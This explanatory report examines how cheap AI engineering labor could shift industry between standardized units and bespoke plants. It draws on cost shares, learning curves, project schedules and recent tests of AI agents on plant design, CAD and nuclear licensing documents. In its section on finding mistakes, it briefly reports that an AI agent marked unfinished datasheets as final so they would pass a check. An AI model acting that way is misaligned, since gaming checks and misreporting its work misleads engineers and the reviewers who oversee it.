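# How Cheap AI Design Labor Affects the Choice Between Standardized Units and Bespoke Plants

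## What is the choice, and why might cheap design labor change it?

Companies that build power stations, chemical works and factories can add capacity by repeating a standard unit many times, or they can have engineers design each plant for its site. Electric power gives a plain example. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about half the capacity of the Hoover Dam. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024), it takes about 1.9 million solar modules of 530 watts each to reach that figure. The modules are identical, and factories produce them in bulk. A single large nuclear reactor also supplies about a gigawatt, but its builders may spend years fitting the plant to the ground under it, the cooling water nearby and the safety rules of the country. (The two options match only in capacity. Solar modules produce nothing at night, so they yield much less electricity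 over a year.)

One reason to repeat a design is to spread the high cost of engineers' time over many copies. AI that does engineering work cheaply would weaken that reason. But the same AI might instead strengthen the case for small units, because companies can redesign, build and test a small thing more often than a large one. The outcome will affect what plants cost and how fast industry could grow in an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories.

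### Unit size and repetition

Discussions of this choice often merge the size of each unit with the number of times builders use the same design. For instance, Columbia Business School's account of its own faculty's research contrasts "custom-built, large-scale" production units with small, modular, mass-produced ones. This leaves out large units built repeatedly to the same design and small units built only once.

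The usual terms for size, "granular" and "lumpy", come from Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*. A granular technology comes in small, cheap units and adds capacity by adding more of them. A lumpy technology comes in large, costly, indivisible units and tends to add capacity by making each unit bigger. These are the ends of a continuum. The definition is not purely about size, because Wilson and colleagues also say granular technologies are more likely to be replicated. But they treat standardization as a separate condition that small units must meet before mass production can pay off.

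For repetition, a standardized design is one that builders use many times with little or no change, and a bespoke plant has a design made for one site or one customer. All four combinations of size and repetition exist:

- **Small and standardized.** The solar module.
- **Large and standardized.** South Korea built a fleet of reactors to one domestic design, the OPR-1000, and its costs fell as the fleet grew, as Lovering (2025), in *Right-Sizing Reactors*, recounts. France built its reactors in series. Costs rose very little within a series and went up when a new, larger series began.
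- **Small and bespoke.** A machine that a toolmaker builds for one factory, to fold one shape of carton.
- **Large and bespoke.** An oil refinery, whose layout depends on the crude oil it will process and the fuels its customers buy. Weber and Snowden-Swan, in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise*, observe that builders usually construct central chemical plants on site to suit the particular location and customer, and rarely make identical copies.

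Large reactors can be built without standardized fleets, as they were in the United States. According to Lovering, the American nuclear industry increased reactor sizes quickly and built a wide variety of designs, through many utilities, vendors and engineering firms. American and French reactors of the 1970s were both lumpy, but French builders repeated their designs more.

### Design cost, scale, learning and lead time

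Design labor is the work of engineers on calculations, drawings, specifications, simulations and design documents. Design cost is the one-time cost of creating a design, however many copies follow. Validation is a different thing: the physical tests, inspections and approvals that show a design works and is safe. If a design costs D to create and each copy costs C to build, then N copies cost

C + D ÷ N

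apiece. Take an invented case in which the design costs $200 million and each plant costs $1 billion to build. A single plant comes to $1.2 billion. Ten copies come to $1.02 billion each, a saving of 15%.

**Economies of unit scale** are the fall in cost per unit of capacity as a single plant or machine gets bigger. Engineers estimate them with a power law:

cost of plant B = cost of plant A × (capacity of B ÷ capacity of A)^n

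The usual value of n is about 0.6. A plant with twice the capacity then costs 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as much, so each unit of capacity costs 24% less. A plant ten times as large costs only about four times as much. Geometry explains part of this. Fabricators form most vessels from flat material, as Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* points out, but a vessel is useful for the volume it holds. Doubling a tank's volume without changing its shape takes only about 59% more sheet.

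The 0.6 figure is a loose rule of thumb. Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs*, an engineering lecture, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.85 and an accuracy of 25% to 50%. Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* (2000) puts the usual range at 0.6 to 0.75. Zoelle and Kuehn (2019), in *Capital Cost Scaling Methodology*, add that the two plants must be as similar as possible, that equipment prices can jump at certain sizes, and that the rule should be used with care when the plants differ greatly in size. The evidence for the nuclear figure is thinner than its frequent use suggests. Lovering traces the standard figure to a 1983 survey of 28 studies, which found exponents from 0.25 to 1. All 28 relied on data from American reactors completed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

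**The learning rate** is the percentage fall in cost each time the cumulative number of units, or cumulative capacity, doubles. In symbols, with learning rate L:

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × (1 − L)^(log₂ N)

At a learning rate of 10%, the second unit costs 90% as much as the first, the fourth 81% and the eighth 73%.

When a buyer chooses a unit size, economies of scale favor large units and learning favors small ones. *Navigating Economies of Scale and Multiples for Nuclear-Powered Data Centers* (Hanna, Abou-Jaoude and colleagues, 2024) works through an illustrative case in which a buyer can order reactors of 1,000 megawatts or 300 megawatts. The first small reactor costs 20% more per kilowatt than the first large one. The learning rate, which is the fall in cost each time the number of units built doubles, is 8% for large reactors and 10% for small ones. To get 1,000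 megawatts, the buyer needs one large reactor or four small ones, and the small ones cost on average about 7% more per kilowatt. At about 6,000 megawatts, which takes six large reactors or twenty small ones, the two options cost the same.

That crossover depends heavily on the assumed 20% penalty, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.85. With the conventional exponent of 0.6, the first small reactor would cost about 62% more per kilowatt. At the same learning rates, small reactors would catch up only after tens of thousands of gigawatts had been built, more than the capacity of all the world's power stations combined. *Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren et al., 2013) is more optimistic about small units, and argues that the savings from learning in mass production generally match the capital savings from building bigger.

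Wilson and colleagues note that a learning rate measured per doubling of capacity mixes two causes of falling cost, bigger units and more units. They also calculate a rate per doubling of the number of units. Research they cite found that larger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Scale also made solar modules cheaper, but the growth was in the factories, which explains over a third of the fall in module costs from 2001 to 2012.

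Experience also has to carry over from one unit to the next. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, describes a "fragmented" case in which competing variants differ so much in materials, design and manufacturing that building one teaches little about the others, so each follows its own learning curve. Bespoke plants could end up in the same position if their designs have little in common.

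**Lead time** is the time from the decision to build until the plant starts producing. It includes design and approval, so it is longer than construction time alone. Lovering reports that Japan's reactors took an average of 4.9 years to construct in the 1990s and 2000s, while the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were completed about seven years late. An iteration cycle is one round of designing, building, testing and correcting.

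### Malhotra and Schmidt's grid

Some technologies are much easier to repeat than others. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) reviews published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and proposes two characteristics that help explain why those rates differ.

One is design complexity, which has three levels: simple, design-intensive and complex. The number of parts matters less than how the parts depend on each other. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with Roberts, Schmidt suggested asking whether changing one component means changing many others, and whether the engineer knows how to change them. A phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage without trouble, but a wind turbine with longer blades will at some point fall apart unless its designers rework the rest.

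The other characteristic is the need for customization, which runs from standardized through mass-customized (a common platform with local adjustments) to fully customized. Three levels on each axis make nine cells. Four technologies show the spread:

| Technology | Design complexity | Need for customization |
|---|---|---|
| Solar module | Simple: few parts, with clear interactions | Standardized: much the same in India as in Switzerland |
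| Rooftop solar system | Simple: uses the same modules | Mass-customized: siting and mounting depend on the roof |
| Wind turbine | Design-intensive: a change to the blades affects other parts | Mass-customized: a standard core, with adjustments for wind and climate |
| Present-day nuclear plant | Complex: many parts interact in ways that are hard to model | Customized: sites and national safety rules differ |

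Malhotra and Schmidt expect learning to be fastest for simple, standardized technologies and slowest for complex or fully customized ones. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) summarizes their reasons. Complex technologies are very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so engineers have to refine them slowly, with data from working plants. When a technology is customized, much of what builders learn in one place doesn't apply in the next.

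The grid is a heuristic that positions technologies by qualitative judgment, and Malhotra told Roberts that the need for customization is the harder axis to quantify. But researchers have begun to use the grid for forecasting. *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) assigns learning rates to the components of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, by matching each component with mature technologies of similar complexity and customization.

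A technology's position on the grid can also change. Early wind turbines came in many local designs, and manufacturers later settled on shared platforms. Schmidt sees small modular reactors as an attempt to move nuclear power from the worst corner toward the middle. Malhotra warned against reading the grid as a case for standardizing everything, since a standard adopted too early can block better designs.

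Neither axis measures size. Roberts noted that complex and customized technologies are often very big, but being large does not make a gas turbine plant bespoke, and a small machine can need a lot of customization.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that cheap design labor will favor bespoke plants. A standard design fits no site perfectly, and buyers accept the poor fit partly because a design of their own would cost too much. In the invented case above, ten copies of a $200 million design saved 15% per plant compared with a one-off. If AI cut the design cost to $20 million, a one-off plant would cost $1.02 billion and each of ten copies $1.002 billion. Sharing the design would then save less than 2%, and a modest gain from fitting the plant to its site, its raw materials or its customer would outweigh that saving. On this view, companies will repeat designs less, and more plants will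 be bespoke, like refineries.

The rival prediction is that cheap design labor will favor small units. Once engineers, human or artificial, can revise a design in hours, building and testing become the slow part of each iteration. A company can build and test a small unit in weeks or months, and can try several versions at once. The builders of a large plant may wait years to find out whether a change worked, and can then correct it only in the next plant. Makers of small units therefore gain more from extra design ideas, because they can try more of them. On this view, small units will improve faster than large ones and take over more of industry.

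### Where cheap design acts

The two predictions concern different questions, and cheap design does not bear on them equally. Its effect on repetition is direct. Suppose a country wants K kilowatts of new capacity, and its builders use m different designs that cost D each. Design then adds

m × D ÷ K

to the cost of every kilowatt. If a design costs $50 million, a gigawatt that comes from one design carries $50 of design cost per kilowatt, and a gigawatt from ten designs carries $500. Cut the cost of a design by nine tenths and the figures are $5 and $50. The extra price of variety has fallen from $450 per kilowatt to $45.

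That expression does not include unit size. If a small unit takes as much design work as a large one, a single design spread over a gigawatt costs the same per kilowatt whether the gigawatt consists of one unit or a thousand, though the small unit may well take less. Cheaper design also does not change the geometry of tanks, or the amount of steel and concrete in a large plant compared with several small ones, so those economies of unit scale would remain even if design were free.

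Cheap design can still affect size indirectly. A company that designs every plant separately needs fewer designs if it builds fewer, larger plants, and this reason for building big weakens as designs get cheaper. Cheap design can also affect size through the iteration cycle, depending on how much of each cycle goes into design rather than construction, testing and approval. Because the effects on repetition and on size are separate, both predictions could come true, as in a factory that makes small machines and changes the design for every customer or every month.

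## How much of a plant's cost and lead time is design work?

Engineering usually makes up 5% to 20% of the cost of an industrial plant. The published figures are hard to compare because most combine design labor with project management, site supervision or permits.

### Engineering's share of the cost

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants chill natural gas until it turns liquid, so that ships can carry it. *LNG Plant Cost Reduction 2014–18* (Songhurst, 2018) divides the typical cost of such a plant into construction (32%), equipment (30%), bulk materials such as piping and wiring (20%), owner's costs (10%), and engineering and project management (8%). The 8% pays mainly for the contractor's home office, which includes managers as well as engineers. The owner's 10% pays for a separate team that oversees the contractor's. Design labor alone is therefore probably below 8% of the total, and it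 would be below 18% even if some of the owner's team also did design.

Chemical plants vary more. *A Framework and Practices for Cost-Effective Engineering* (1998), a guide from the Construction Industry Institute, puts engineering at 5–10% of total installed cost (the full cost of building the plant, including engineering) for projects that mostly install standard equipment, and at 15–20% for plants with a custom process design. The researchers studied whether companies could cut engineering to 2%, and concluded that they could for the standard projects but not for the custom ones.

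Those figures are old, but they agree with at least one practitioner's rule. On the engineering forum Eng-Tips, an engineer with more than 15 years of experience on chemical plant projects allows 15% for home-office engineering, plus 5% for field costs such as construction management. Another contributor warns that such percentages are too low for very small jobs. When a crew changes a few pipes and valves, engineers still have to update the drawings and the safety review, so engineering can reach 20–40% of the cost.

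Nuclear plants have the highest figure of the four, but it also includes the most work other than design. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cost model of a well-run American reactor project of the 1980s. Design and management account for $325 million of the project's $1,456 million cost, or about 22%. That $325 million also covers site supervision, quality control, testing and start-up, and the underlying accounts do not show how much went to designers. Owner's costs are separate and typically come to 10–20% of a nuclear project's cost before interest.

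For utility-scale solar, the available figures give only an upper limit on design's share of the cost. Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* that a large American solar farm cost $1.15 per watt in early 2024. About 20 cents of that, or 17%, went to non-labor "soft costs", which exclude hardware and installation work. Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for the International Renewable Energy Agency, find that soft costs average 18% of the total across several dozen countries, from 10% in Saudi Arabia to 26% in Hungary. Their category includes system design, profit margin, financing, permitting, customer acquisition and applications for incentives. If design made up a third of the 18%, it would be 6% of the total. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* use a narrower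 category, "office work", but it includes everything the installer does away from the site.

All of these figures leave out the design work done by equipment makers, which is included in the price of a compressor or a solar module. The cost of that work is probably tiny for a mass-produced module, because it is spread over millions of copies, but it could be substantial for a compressor built to one customer's specification.

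### The ceiling on savings

Suppose design is a share s of a plant's cost, and AI makes it k times cheaper. Design then costs s ÷ k, and everything else costs what it did before. The saving, as a share of the original total, is

s − s ÷ k = s(1 − 1/k)

If design makes up 15% of a plant's cost (s = 15%) and becomes ten times cheaper (k = 10), the plant becomes 13.5% cheaper. If design became a hundred times cheaper, the saving would be 14.9%, and the most it could ever be is 15%. Most of the gain comes early, since halving the cost of design already saves 7.5%.

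| Plant | Design share (s) | Saving if design is 2 times cheaper | Saving if design is 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| Chemical, standard equipment | 5–10% | 2.5–5% | 4.5–9% |
| Chemical, custom process | 15–20% | 7.5–10% | 13.5–18% |
| Nuclear, well-run project | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| Utility-scale solar | Below 18% | Below 9% | Below 16% |

The LNG, nuclear and solar rows overstate the savings from AI, because their shares include work other than design. If 5 percentage points of a 15% share pay for people who supervise crews on site, and AI doesn't reduce that cost, the saving from a tenfold cut in the cost of design work falls from 13.5% to 9%.

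The $200 million design of the invented plant in the introduction was about 17% of the plant's cost. That share is realistic for a custom chemical plant but about twice the LNG figure. A new design never added very much to the cost of a plant like Songhurst's, so cheaper design does less to weaken the case for repeating an existing one.

Kshetry's *The AI Paradox in EPC*, a company blog post about engineering, procurement and construction (EPC), estimates that AI will cut engineering hours by 25% and project costs by about 5%. Kshetry multiplies the 25% by an assumed share of 15–25% of installed cost, which gives 4–6%. The post gives no source for the 25%, and the share includes project management. If the share were Songhurst's 8%, the same cut in hours would save 2%. The 5% figure is best treated as an illustration of the formula. Kshetry also expects a further 12–27% saving from better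 decisions about design, purchasing, scheduling and risk, but labels each component of that range as an assumption. Roland Berger's *AI in EPC* reports smaller savings of 10–20% of engineering hours in targeted disciplines.

### Design in the schedule

Every hour of design labor adds to a plant's cost, but it delays the plant only if another step has to wait for it.

Songhurst lists four stages for an LNG project. A feasibility study assesses whether the project makes sense. Concept selection settles the main choices, such as the site, the process and the number of production lines. Front-end engineering design defines the plant well enough for contractors to price it. The last stage is EPC, in which the contractor completes the detailed drawings, buys the equipment and builds the plant. Investors normally commit their money between the third and fourth stages, once sales contracts and government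 approvals are in place. Testing and start-up follow construction.

The early design stages delay everything after them, because nobody can order a compressor before engineers have settled the flows, temperatures and pressures it must handle. The first part of detailed engineering also tends to delay the rest, because engineers can't finish designing the foundations until they have specified the large equipment and suppliers have sent back its exact weights and dimensions. Much of the later design work can overlap with construction. For example, designers can finish the drawings for cables and instruments while crews pour the foundations.

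The schedule below uses invented durations to show how this affects lead time.

| Stage | Months | Does the project wait for design? |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility and concept | 9 | Yes |
| Front-end engineering design | 12 | Yes |
| Bids, permits and investment decision | 9 | Mostly no: it waits for companies and officials |
| First part of detailed engineering | 6 | Yes |
| Construction, with remaining design and procurement alongside | 36 | Only if drawings fall behind the crews |
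| Testing and start-up | 6 | No |

The total is 78 months, and design work holds up the project for 27 of them, or 35%. If those stages went ten times faster, the plant would be ready about 24 months sooner, a saving of 31%. That is more than double the cost saving from a tenfold cut at s = 15%. This estimate holds only if engineers are busy for all 27 months. In practice, some of that time goes to soil surveys, owner reviews, and waiting for suppliers' data. If design labor fills only half of it, the saving falls to 12 months, or 16%.

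Projects often have bottlenecks other than design. Songhurst notes that builders of the Nigerian LNG plants had to load a swamp with rock for 18 months before the ground was stable enough to build on. If that work can begin while detailed engineering is still under way, finishing the drawings early doesn't shorten the project. Gas power stations now have a similar problem with equipment. Dardour and Zamora report delivery times of up to five to seven years for many gas turbines, long enough to finish almost any detailed design in the meantime. They also report that developers can typically complete combined solar, wind and battery projects within one to two years, once they have permits and a grid connection. That period includes design, purchasing and construction, so faster design can save months at most.

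Some delays come from how companies divide up the design work. In a traditional LNG project, the owner invites new bids for each stage, and must prepare documents, evaluate offers and obtain approvals every time. Songhurst recommends choosing one contractor at the start for concept, front-end design, and engineering, procurement and construction (EPC). AI could help write and compare the bids, but the owner can also remove most of these delays by changing the contract.

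Nuclear projects may have more to gain before construction begins. Forsyth and colleagues cite guidance from the U.S. Department of Energy and the International Atomic Energy Agency that planning should take up to half of a project's timeline. The well-run reactor in their paper took 72 months to build, so planning could take as much as six years. Much of that time would go to licensing, finance and site work, which cheap design labor does little to shorten.

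### Choices on the drawing board

Even when engineering is a small part of a plant's budget, design decisions can determine much of what the rest of the plant costs. BCG's *How GenAI Tackles Overdesign in Capital Projects* repeats a well-known rule of thumb, not a measured result, that the design phase determines up to 80% of a project's lifecycle cost. Better design could remove only part of that 80%, because designers decide how much steel a plant contains, for example, but every design needs some steel.

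In the LNG industry, large oil companies often give suppliers their own detailed specifications instead of accepting standard equipment. According to Songhurst, people in the industry say this can add 20–50% to the cost of equipment and materials, and some suppliers describe stripping down a standard machine and rebuilding it to satisfy the customer. Equipment and bulk materials make up half the cost of an LNG plant. If all of it carried this premium, removing the premium would save 8–17% of the plant's total cost, which is at least as much as the entire engineering budget. The real saving is likely lower, since not every item is bespoke and some of the special requirements may be worth their price.

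Safety margins are another case. Designers of LNG plants typically add about 10% to capacity to make sure the plant reaches its promised output. Under the six-tenths rule for economies of unit scale, a plant with 10% more capacity costs about 6% more. More accurate calculations might let engineers trim the margin where they are confident, but owners can often use the extra capacity later to raise production.

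### Late, incomplete and wrong drawings

Design errors are expensive mainly because they disrupt other people's work. Forsyth and colleagues describe a supplier making a reactor component who finds that the tolerances on the drawing are wrong. The supplier sends the drawing back and the factory loses time. The component arrives late, so crews on site wait for it, and the plant opens later. The owner pays the engineers to correct the drawing, and only this payment is recorded as engineering. The owner also pays the supplier for the lost factory time, the construction companies for the idle hours, and the banks for extra interest.

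Wrong information at the start of design can have the same effect. At the Vogtle plant, contractors billed the owners an extra $58 million for excavation, alleging that the owners had given them incorrect and incomplete information about the ground. The owners paid half, and the contractors sued for the rest.

To estimate how such costs add up, Forsyth and colleagues compare two cost models of the same 1,144-megawatt reactor. The well-run project costs $1.456 billion and takes 72 months to build. The other, which represents the median American experience of the time, costs $2.529 billion and takes 98 months. With interest, the overrun comes to $1.31 billion in 1987 dollars. They attribute 47.7% of it to rework, 30.1% to low productivity on site, 18.2% to financing and 4.0% to late deliveries. They then divide the overrun among the parties:

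| Party | Share of cost overrun caused | Share of cost overrun received as payment | Share of delay caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 38% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 31% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | None | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 13% | 40.1% |
| Creditors | None | 18% | None |

On these figures, design and management caused $532 million of overruns, about 1.6 times the $325 million that the same team was supposed to cost in the well-run project. The team's own cost also rises when a project goes badly, from 22% of the plant's cost to about a third.

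The division of blame for the cost overrun depends heavily on assumptions, and Forsyth and colleagues call it a stylized exercise. For rework, they rate the skill of the designers and the builders from 0 to 2 and convert each rating into extra work, assuming that an inexperienced design firm can add 30% to the total investment. Small changes in the ratings change the result a lot. For example, lowering the builders' rating from 1.5 to 1.0 raises their share of the overrun from 26.1% to 38.2%.

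For low productivity, they use a survey from 1980 of workers at 11 American nuclear sites. The workers attributed about 24 lost hours a week to six causes, not counting rework:

- missing materials (6.8 hours)
- overcrowded work areas (4.6)
- missing tools (4.3)
- problems between crews (3.5)
- waiting for inspections (2.6)
- waiting for instructions (2.3)

The survey did not ask which company was at fault. Forsyth and colleagues judged that design and management could have contributed to every cause except missing tools, which puts their share of the lost hours between 19% and 82%. They took the midpoint and scaled it down to 44% so that the parties' shares would add up to 100%. Several of these causes, such as overcrowding, have more to do with planning the work than with drawings, so better design software would not necessarily fix them.

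### Starting before the design is finished

Builders who start construction with an unfinished design risk having to tear out work when the drawings change. Forsyth and colleagues list low design completion among the problems of recent Western reactor projects. Starting before the design is finished is widely blamed for overruns, but its cost is hard to isolate.

Their model includes a factor of 1.107 for unfinished design, or roughly 11% more direct work. They inferred this factor rather than measuring it. They calculated how much rework would explain the gap between the two reactors, removed the parts they had assigned to unskilled designers and builders, and attributed the rest to unfinished design. They then held the regulator responsible for all of this remaining rework, because American regulators often ordered design changes during construction in the 1970s and 1980s. They acknowledge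 that designers would bear some of the responsibility. If designers bore all of it, the share of the cost overrun caused by design and management would rise from 41% to about 60%.

The evidence that the design firm matters is firmer. Forsyth and colleagues cite a 1981 analysis by Komanoff, with a cost sample of 46 American reactors. Cost per kilowatt and construction time each fell by 7% every time the number of plants by the same architect-engineer, the firm that designs everything around the reactor itself, doubled. But this is a correlation with the firm's experience, and it does not show how complete the drawings were when construction began. Productivity data from Vogtle have a similar limitation. In 2020 and 2021, crews there spent 1.3 to 1.4 hours for every hour of planned progress, but that ratio combines every cause of lost time.

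Even with these uncertainties, better design could be worth about as much as cheaper design. In the reactor model, preventing half of the overruns that design and management caused would save $266 million. Making the original $325 million of design and management work ten times cheaper would save $293 million. To get the first saving, builders would have to use cheap design labor to complete and check the drawings before they pour concrete. If they use it instead to keep changing the plant during construction, rework could increase.

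## How much engineering work can AI do now?

AI agents can now draft a preliminary design for a chemical plant in just over a day, for a few hundred dollars in computing fees. They are much less reliable at finding the mistakes in it. People still have to collect data about the site, test the equipment and take responsibility for the design.

In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) tested AI agents on most of the steps in designing a plant. The task was to design a plant near Rotterdam that makes 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used ordinary engineering software for most of the calculations. In about 28 hours in late October 2026, they produced a process simulation, piping drawings, equipment lists, a 3D layout, a cost estimate and a hazard study. The design sessions cost $224 in model usage fees, excluding a supervising session,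 human time and any outside review.

Schweidtmann intervened eight times. One intervention was the original brief, and the other seven set budgets, fixed bugs in the platform or settled questions the agents had escalated. No independent engineer has reviewed the design. The test therefore shows that agents can produce a connected set of plant documents, but not that the plant would work.

### From the process to the piping drawings

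Engineers begin by choosing a process, meaning the chemical route and the sequence of main steps. The ammonia test gives little evidence of how well AI can do this, because the first task specified the route, and making ammonia from natural gas is one of the best-documented processes in the industry. Schweidtmann expects new processes to need more care. Models may reuse familiar arrangements, and engineers have less data on how new reactions and materials behave.

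Other researchers have tested this step more directly. *Context is all you need* (2026) examines whether recent models can both choose a process and write its simulation. *From Text to Simulation* (2026) uses 1,000 process descriptions, some with critical information deliberately left out, and compares AI agents with three chemical engineers. Both tests end with a simulation, so neither can show whether the process would work in a real plant.

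A process simulation calculates the flows, temperatures and pressures throughout a plant. The ammonia agents built one for about $30, and it converged, meaning the calculation settled on a consistent answer. When Schweidtmann changed the temperature of the feed gas, the software recalculated the whole plant in 72 seconds.

Some of the results rest on weak assumptions. The agents' instructions recommended methods for predicting how the gas mixture behaves at about 155 times atmospheric pressure. The simulator could not run these methods, so the agents used a substitute and recorded the decision. The agents also assumed the performance of several reactors and separators instead of calculating it. The plant's energy use and carbon dioxide emissions were still in or near the published ranges for ammonia plants. This comparison was not fully blind, because one agent opened a reference document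 that contained some of those ranges.

Simulations of fluid flow or mechanical stress can take much longer. Engineers sometimes replace them with a fast approximation, or surrogate model, which they train on the results of many full simulations. A surrogate is reliable mainly for designs similar to the ones in its training data. S&P Global (2026) reports that companies have used AI to cut complex engineering simulations from weeks to 24 hours, but it does not say whether the time saved came from surrogates or from less manual preparation.

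After the simulation, engineers draw piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which show the pipes, valves and sensors and how they connect. Agents drew 14 sheets for the ammonia plant for about $35, including reviews by other agents. Models can also read existing P&IDs, which is useful to companies that want to modify an old plant. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) reports that in two case studies, models were more accurate when they extracted the equipment labels first and then worked out the connections than when they did both in one step.

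### Computer-aided design of parts

Individual parts need computer-aided design (CAD) models that engineers can edit and factories can use. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of AI model and agent software on 100 tasks that involve making such models. Each task's score combines how closely the shape matches a reference with how many of the specified dimensions are right. The results below, from September 2026, are averages that include partial credit, so a score of 61% doesn't mean the system completed 61% of the tasks.

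| Task | Best average score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 85% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Create a part from a written description | 55% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Create a part, then a modified version of it | 44% | GPT-6 Astra |
| All 100 tasks | 61% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The scoring is strict. On a part with many dimensions, ten wrong or unmeasurable ones reduce the score to zero. On one plate with 86 dimensions, nine of the 13 systems scored zero, while Claude Fable 5.1 got every dimension right. Scores are rising quickly. With the same agent software, Claude Opus 5 averaged 63% on engineering drawings and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 85%. The work is also cheap. GPT-6 Astra averaged 14 minutes and about $3 per task.

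*RealCADBench* (2026), also from September, draws 12,632 tasks from factory-automation products. It scores a generated part from 0 to 1 by how much its volume overlaps with that of the correct part. Six leading models scored between 0.28 and 0.54, depending on the model and whether it worked from text, drawings or pictures.

A part can have the right shape and still be too weak. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) therefore also checks designs with finite element analysis, which calculates how a part deforms and where stress builds up. The best first attempts scored 33% on single parts and 15% on products with several parts. Only one setup, which could retry after seeing the analysis, produced anything that passed every check. The May test used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it probably understates what the models of late 2026 can do.

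### Finding mistakes

Much of the possible saving from better design depends on catching errors before construction starts. Schweidtmann tested automated checks by planting faults in the ammonia design. The checks are ordinary programs that apply 466 fixed rules, such as that a pipe must have the same diameter in two documents. They caught all 19 faults that Schweidtmann wrote with the rules in mind. A separate agent wrote 12 faults without seeing the rules, and the checks identified only four of them.

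Some of the faults they failed to identify were dangerous:

- a relief valve set to open above the pressure that its vessel could withstand by design
- ordinary carbon steel for a drum at −33 °C, where such steel can become brittle
- a valve that would open instead of closing if its control failed

In the first two cases, the software reported that a file had changed, but not that anything was wrong with it.

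AI reviewers can find problems that no fixed rule covers. During the ammonia project, they sent work back 13 times. They noticed, for instance, that designers had used heat-transfer figures for gas near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at 150 times that pressure. A reviewer also caught an agent that had marked unfinished datasheets as final so that they would pass a check. But the reviewers ran on the same model as the designers, so they could miss the same errors.

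A design can pass its checks and still be unfit to build. In a further experiment, Schweidtmann told an agent to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. In 49 minutes, and for $8.55, the agent changed 128 of the 161 files that another agent had listed as affected. The checks then reported no errors, but the agent had not resized any pipes, and by its own calculation the flow in 36 of them was now too fast. The agent reported this problem, and its tight budget may have contributed to it.

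Models also have trouble with drawings that people made. *CivilCADBench* (2026), a test on sets of civil engineering drawings, finds that leading models fail on information that printing discards, such as the named layers that organize the lines in a CAD file. The paper also cites an earlier test, DrawingVQA, that found a large gap between models and professionals on questions about construction drawings.

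### Writing licensing documents

To show regulators that a plant is safe, nuclear developers submit applications that can run to thousands of pages. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI tool draft one chapter of a safety document at Idaho National Laboratory. The chapter described a hypothetical small reactor in a real test building. Nuclear safety analysts estimated that starting from the draft would take about half as long as writing the chapter by hand, but nobody timed the two methods.

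The analysts also found serious errors. The draft described cooling and control systems that the reactor did not have, and listed its thermal power as 600 megawatts, though the building can host at most 20. In a separate comparison, the tool gave the building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimeters per second instead of the 5,500 in the source document. The tool used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On the section used in that comparison, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct leak limit and received full marks for accuracy, completeness and citations.

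The Department of Energy (2026) describes a later test of software from Everstar. The software converted an existing safety document into a 208-page part of an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American commercial reactors. This took one day, compared with the four to six weeks a team typically needs. The comparison covers only the first draft. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert found the result consistent with a "Revision 0" document, the first version that goes out for review. The software still needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from normal operating ranges.

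The larger claims are about whole permit applications. Microsoft's *Aalo Atomics sees 92% cut in permit time with Azure* (2026) reports that the reactor company Aalo expects permitting to take four months instead of four years. Aalo also expects to save $80 million a year once it makes hundreds of reactors annually. Elsewhere, Microsoft says the 92% cut has already happened, but this more detailed account supports only a forecast. Even if AI drafted applications instantly, permitting would still take longer than four months unless regulators also reviewed them much faster.

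The AI Now Institute, a research organization, opposes this use of AI altogether. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even minute errors can compromise nuclear safety. The wrong leak limit is an error of this kind. Experts can catch such errors by checking every number against its source, but this takes up some of the time the AI saved.

### Savings at engineering contractors

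Worley, a large engineering contractor, told S&P Global that AI had cut due diligence from six months to three weeks, and proposal writing from weeks to minutes. S&P Global does not explain how Worley measured either figure, and neither task is plant design. Fabricio Sousa, who heads Worley's consulting business, said that AI was mainly making projects more reliable and helping them start production sooner, rather than making each one cheaper.

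ENR's *Worley, Bloomfire Deploy AI Platform for Industrial Project Clients* gives better figures for how much Worley's staff use one of its tools, a system that lets about 3,000 employees search old reports and drawings. In the first two months after the full launch, they averaged five searches each per month. That is light use, and the figure doesn't show how much time the searches saved. Worley (2026) has since announced plans to invest $70 million over two years in digital tools, AI and its growth businesses.

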